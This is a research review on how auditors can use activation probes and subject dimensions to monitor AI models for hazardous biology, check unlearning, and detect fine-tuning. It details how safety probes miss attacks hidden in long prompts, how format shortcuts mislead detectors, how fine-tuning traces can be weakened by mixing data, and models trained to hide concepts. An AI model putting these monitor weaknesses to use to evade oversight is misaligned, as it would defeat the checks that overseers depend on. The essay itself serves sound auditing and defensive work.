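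The best layer to steer can change between datasets. In the same study, Al Ghussin and colleagues used development questions to choose layer 26 of Qwen2.5-72B, but layers 2 and 3 worked best for multiple-choice questions in the later evaluation data. Choosing the layer on the evaluation data would have made the result look better than that of the method they submitted. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for questions with two options, which selects the steering strength on a validation set and averages the results over three random assignments of letters to the options.

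For MMLU, separate tuning would not require new questions. Roh and colleagues used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, which leaves 8,342 of the benchmark's 14,042. They could test the strength and mask size already chosen for each subject on these remaining questions. For subjects with few or none left, they could choose the settings on half of the evaluation questions, test them on the other half, and then swap the halves.

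## What could an auditor use a subject dimension for?

A subject dimension could be useful even if steering along it adds no knowledge. An auditor, someone who checks a model for its developer, a customer or a regulator, might read the dimension to flag text on a sensitive subject such as hazardous biology. For this, the dimension only has to track the subject, so its value must rise on biology text in any format, whether or not the model can answer questions about it. To confirm that a model has lost its knowledge of a hazardous subject, the auditor would need a dimension that reflects subject knowledge. To find out what a developer fine-tuned a model on, the auditor needs a difference between two versions of the model that reveals the training subject even when the text is about something else. The evidence on all three uses comes from probes, whole hidden states and neurons rather than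 from single dimensions.

### Flagging text on a sensitive subject

AI companies already monitor their models' activations for dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

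This probe learns to recognise harmful exchanges, not a subject. A detector that only tracked biology would also flag students, doctors and farmers, so at best it could serve as a first stage. False alarms are acceptable at that stage, which in an earlier version of Anthropic's system passed about 10% of traffic to the second. But a first stage must miss few harmful exchanges, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags.

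A change in prompt length can cause such misses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested the probes on long prompts that combined a request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
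|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single values | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average in a ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging the scores of all the tokens in a long prompt fails because the harmless tokens dilute the signal. Taking the highest scores avoids dilution, but a long prompt will nearly always contain some harmless token that scores high. Averaging within short windows avoids most of both problems, and the findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. Roh and colleagues' importance score also averages over the whole prompt, so a monitor that read dimension 2106 the same way would probably miss a biology question inside a long document.

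Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts also worked but required 22 times the resources. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) also trains on long inputs, using transcripts of AI agents with labels for separate chunks of each transcript.

The form of a sentence can cause false alarms. The probes in *False Sense of Security* separated harmful requests from ordinary instructions with over 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets. The paper then used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless texts correctly. On two of the datasets, paraphrasing these texts into a different sentence form raised accuracy from 21–37% to 83–100%. The content was harmless both times, so the form must have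 caused most of the errors. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original data, which makes it a simple baseline for any monitor.

The choice of harmless text can also make a detector look better than it is. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports a version of the AUC that gives most weight to low false-alarm rates. With Llama-3.1-8B, the paper's own biology probe scored 96.0% when the harmless texts were random conversations, but 68.3% when both the harmful and the harmless texts were about biology. Its chemistry probe scored 99.9% against MMLU questions and 68.0% against harmless chemistry conversations with real users. An auditor who used only MMLU as the harmless set would have thought the probe nearly perfect. Exam format doesn't fully explain the high MMLU score, because the probe scored 81.2%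 against GPQA, which also consists of exam questions, at graduate level.

The same researchers wrote 448 harmless prompts around 64 terms linked to biological weapons, using contexts such as crossword clues and code comments. Every probe and a language model fine-tuned as a classifier did worse on these than on the main tests. They also found that the hidden state rarely gave the best results. In the chemistry tests, reading the output of the MLP blocks instead raised scores by 7 to 12 points, so subject dimensions read from the hidden state may start at a disadvantage.

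### A detector trained on exam prompts

Suppose an auditor trains a detector on virology exam questions and ordinary chat messages, and it classifies 98% of held-out examples correctly. Only the virology examples are in exam format, so the detector can succeed by recognising the format. The auditor then runs it on 10,000 messages and gets the following results, which are invented for this example.

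| Messages | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Virology, exam format | 20 | 19 |
| Virology, plain questions | 180 | 27 |
| Harmless quizzes on other subjects | 400 | 300 |
| Other harmless messages | 9,400 | 47 |

The detector catches 46 of the 200 virology messages and misses 85% of the plain questions. Of its 393 flags, 347 are false alarms, including 300 on quizzes. Devbunova's standard probe made the same kind of mistake with user requests rewritten as benchmark questions.

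The overall figures don't show how often the detector flags harmless quizzes. It classifies about 95% of messages correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would get about 98% right. It flags 3.5% of harmless messages overall, but 75% of harmless quizzes and 0.5% of other harmless messages. In a school where half of the harmless messages were quizzes, it would flag 38% of harmless messages. Adding plain virology questions and quizzes on other subjects to the training data would remove the quiz-format shortcut.

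### Checking whether knowledge is gone

A model can use a text about biology even if it hasn't learned the facts in training. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and removed documents related to hazardous biology from some of the training data. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject but still did well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They must have represented the passage's content in some form to use it, so a biology dimension might be just as active in a model that lacks the knowledge.

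An auditor could also make the opposite error and miss knowledge that a model still has. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its hidden states on hazardous text become orthogonal to the original ones. A biology dimension could become inactive after such training, yet the knowledge soon returned when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated Wikipedia text. They measured accuracy rather than subject dimensions, so both scenarios are inferences, but anyone could test these scenarios on the models they released.

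Exam scores are a more direct check, but they can also mislead. The study used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions whose answers are themselves harmless but indicate knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Always picking the longest option scores 46%. Three other language models scored 50% to 55% when they saw only the options. All three got the same 405 questions right this way, and the researchers labelled those questions as open to shortcuts.

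| Training data | All questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The strongly filtered model scores less than 10 points above guessing without the shortcut questions. An auditor who saw only its score of 39.9% with those questions included might conclude that it had kept a good deal of hazardous knowledge.

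The fill-in version never shows the model the options together. The researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted it for length, and counted the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer. The filtered models scored no better than chance. A fill-in test is harder for any model, so an auditor should also give it to the unfiltered model.

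The shortcut questions still measure some knowledge. Strong filtering lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, compared with 8.5 points on the others. If the shortcuts required no biology, removing biology documents should have made little difference. Familiarity with a field probably helps a model guess which option sounds right, so an audit should report accuracy on both sets of questions.

Filtering might also have removed exam questions from the training data and left the model less familiar with their format. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the questions without shortcuts, and the gap between them stayed at nearly 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format can't explain the filtered model's lower score.

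In another experiment, they searched for changes to the hidden states that would make the models answer 32 held-out questions correctly, then applied the same changes to the test questions. The changes raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly well but didn't work on the fill-in version. The researchers suspect that the models picked up general heuristics for multiple-choice questions. The gains from steering subject dimensions could come from the same heuristics.

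### Finding what a model learned in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can shift a model's hidden states on every text, including text unrelated to the subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they calculated the average difference for each of the first five tokens:

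δⱼ = average over texts of (fine-tuned hidden state − original hidden state) at token j

The web texts were the same for both models, so their content can't be the source of the difference, δⱼ. To interpret δⱼ, the researchers converted it into words the model associates with it, and also used it to steer the fine-tuned model as it answered unrelated requests. One model had learned false facts about baking from invented documents. The words for its δⱼ included "culinary", and when the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began explaining how to bake a cake.

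The experiment covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A language model acting as an investigator received results from the activation differences between the original and fine-tuned models, and could send five prompts to them. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best investigator without the activation differences did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

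The steered text resembled the training data in both subject and format, so a model trained on biology exams might produce traces of exams as well as of biology. If the clearest trace were "Answer:", the auditor would have learned the format but perhaps little about the subject. Fine-tuning copies of a model on the same facts in different formats, and on different facts in the same format, would show which traces come from the format and which from the subject.

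Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training document has the same theme, so a model can improve its predictions by always shifting them towards that theme. When they replaced the part of the hidden state along δⱼ with the original model's value, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training text. Two of the three models they tested got better at predicting ordinary web text.

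A developer could weaken the traces, even without intending to. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training documents reduced them considerably, and with one for every training document, the investigators no longer identified the subject reliably. General training for conversation left little or no trace. So an auditor can't treat a missing trace as evidence that nobody trained the model on hazardous biology.

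*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) offers further evidence that traces appear on unrelated text. Researchers fine-tuned 20 models to each hide one of five concepts. Linear probes could identify the concept from the hidden states in every setting, including off-topic conversations. The researchers pooled hidden states from all the models, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise individual models. Testing the probes on a newly trained model would show how much they depend on the concept.

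### Do error signals transfer between subjects?

An auditor may also want a warning when a model is likely to be wrong. Earlier researchers found that they could predict a model's errors on general-knowledge questions from fewer than 0.1% of its MLP neurons. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether these "hallucination neurons" are the same in six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained one classifier per domain and tested it on all six. The average AUC was 0.783 on the domain a classifier was trained on but only 0.563 on the others, not far above chance.

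Vaddi and Vaddi favour two explanations. Models may store knowledge of each domain in different neurons, which fail separately, or each domain may require its own kind of reasoning, with its own neurons. They also consider that a model's confidence may be miscalibrated differently across domains, and acknowledge that they can't settle the question with their data.

Answer format is another possible explanation, because each domain comes from one dataset with its own task. The general-knowledge questions have short free answers, the finance task asks for the sentiment of a sentence, and the code task asks whether a program has a security flaw. The best transfer was between science and law (0.722 from science to law, 0.698 from law to science), whose datasets are the only two of the six with multiple-choice questions. The researchers attribute this transfer to the structured reasoning that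 both fields require.

Format could even explain why some classifiers did worse than guessing. In one model, the classifier trained on code had an AUC of 0.210 on moral judgements. If the model answers "yes" too often in one dataset and "no" too often in the other, a neuron that promotes "yes" would predict errors in the first and correct answers in the second, even if it had nothing to do with code or morality. Testing each domain in two formats would show whether format or subject explains the result.

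Setting the neurons to zero changed the share of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, so the neurons may help flag errors but not prevent them. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest choosing a separate detector for each domain. An auditor could use a subject dimension to choose the detector, although Hipolito Garcia and colleagues' results are a reason to check whether choosing by subject works best.

### What an audit report should state

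A reader of an audit needs to know which claim the evidence supports and where that claim might fail. The table gives both for dimension 2106.

| What to state | Published evidence on dimension 2106 |
|---|---|
| The claim: tracking, knowledge or a training trace | High values on biological terms |
| Exact model and version | Instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B |
| Layers, and how values are combined | Average over all layers |
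| Prompt formats tested | Multiple-choice exam prompts that name the subject |
| False alarms and misses in each format | None reported |
| Alternative explanations excluded | The opening marker and the words of the header as the source of the highest values |
| Alternative explanations still open | A response to molecules or technical terms, and an indirect effect of the header |

Kramár and colleagues' results show why error rates should be reported separately for each prompt format. They list false alarms for four kinds of harmless prompt and misses for five kinds of attack, and no method was best on all of them. Their chosen probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but on 6.7% of harmless questions about security. A biology monitor needs the same comparison of false alarms on general chat and on harmless biology prompts. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), which examines how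 models refuse biology requests, labels its prompts by hazard level and by framing, such as educational, role play or direct, so results can be reported for each combination.

If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Zero false alarms on 448 prompts would only rule out rates above about 0.7%. To support a rate as low as 0.05%, an auditor would need about 6,000 harmless prompts in each format, with no false alarms.

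An audit also applies only to the model version the auditor tested. Fine-tuning can shift hidden states even on unrelated text, so a threshold that worked before an update may flag too much or too little afterwards. The auditor should state in the report which changes to the model require a new test.
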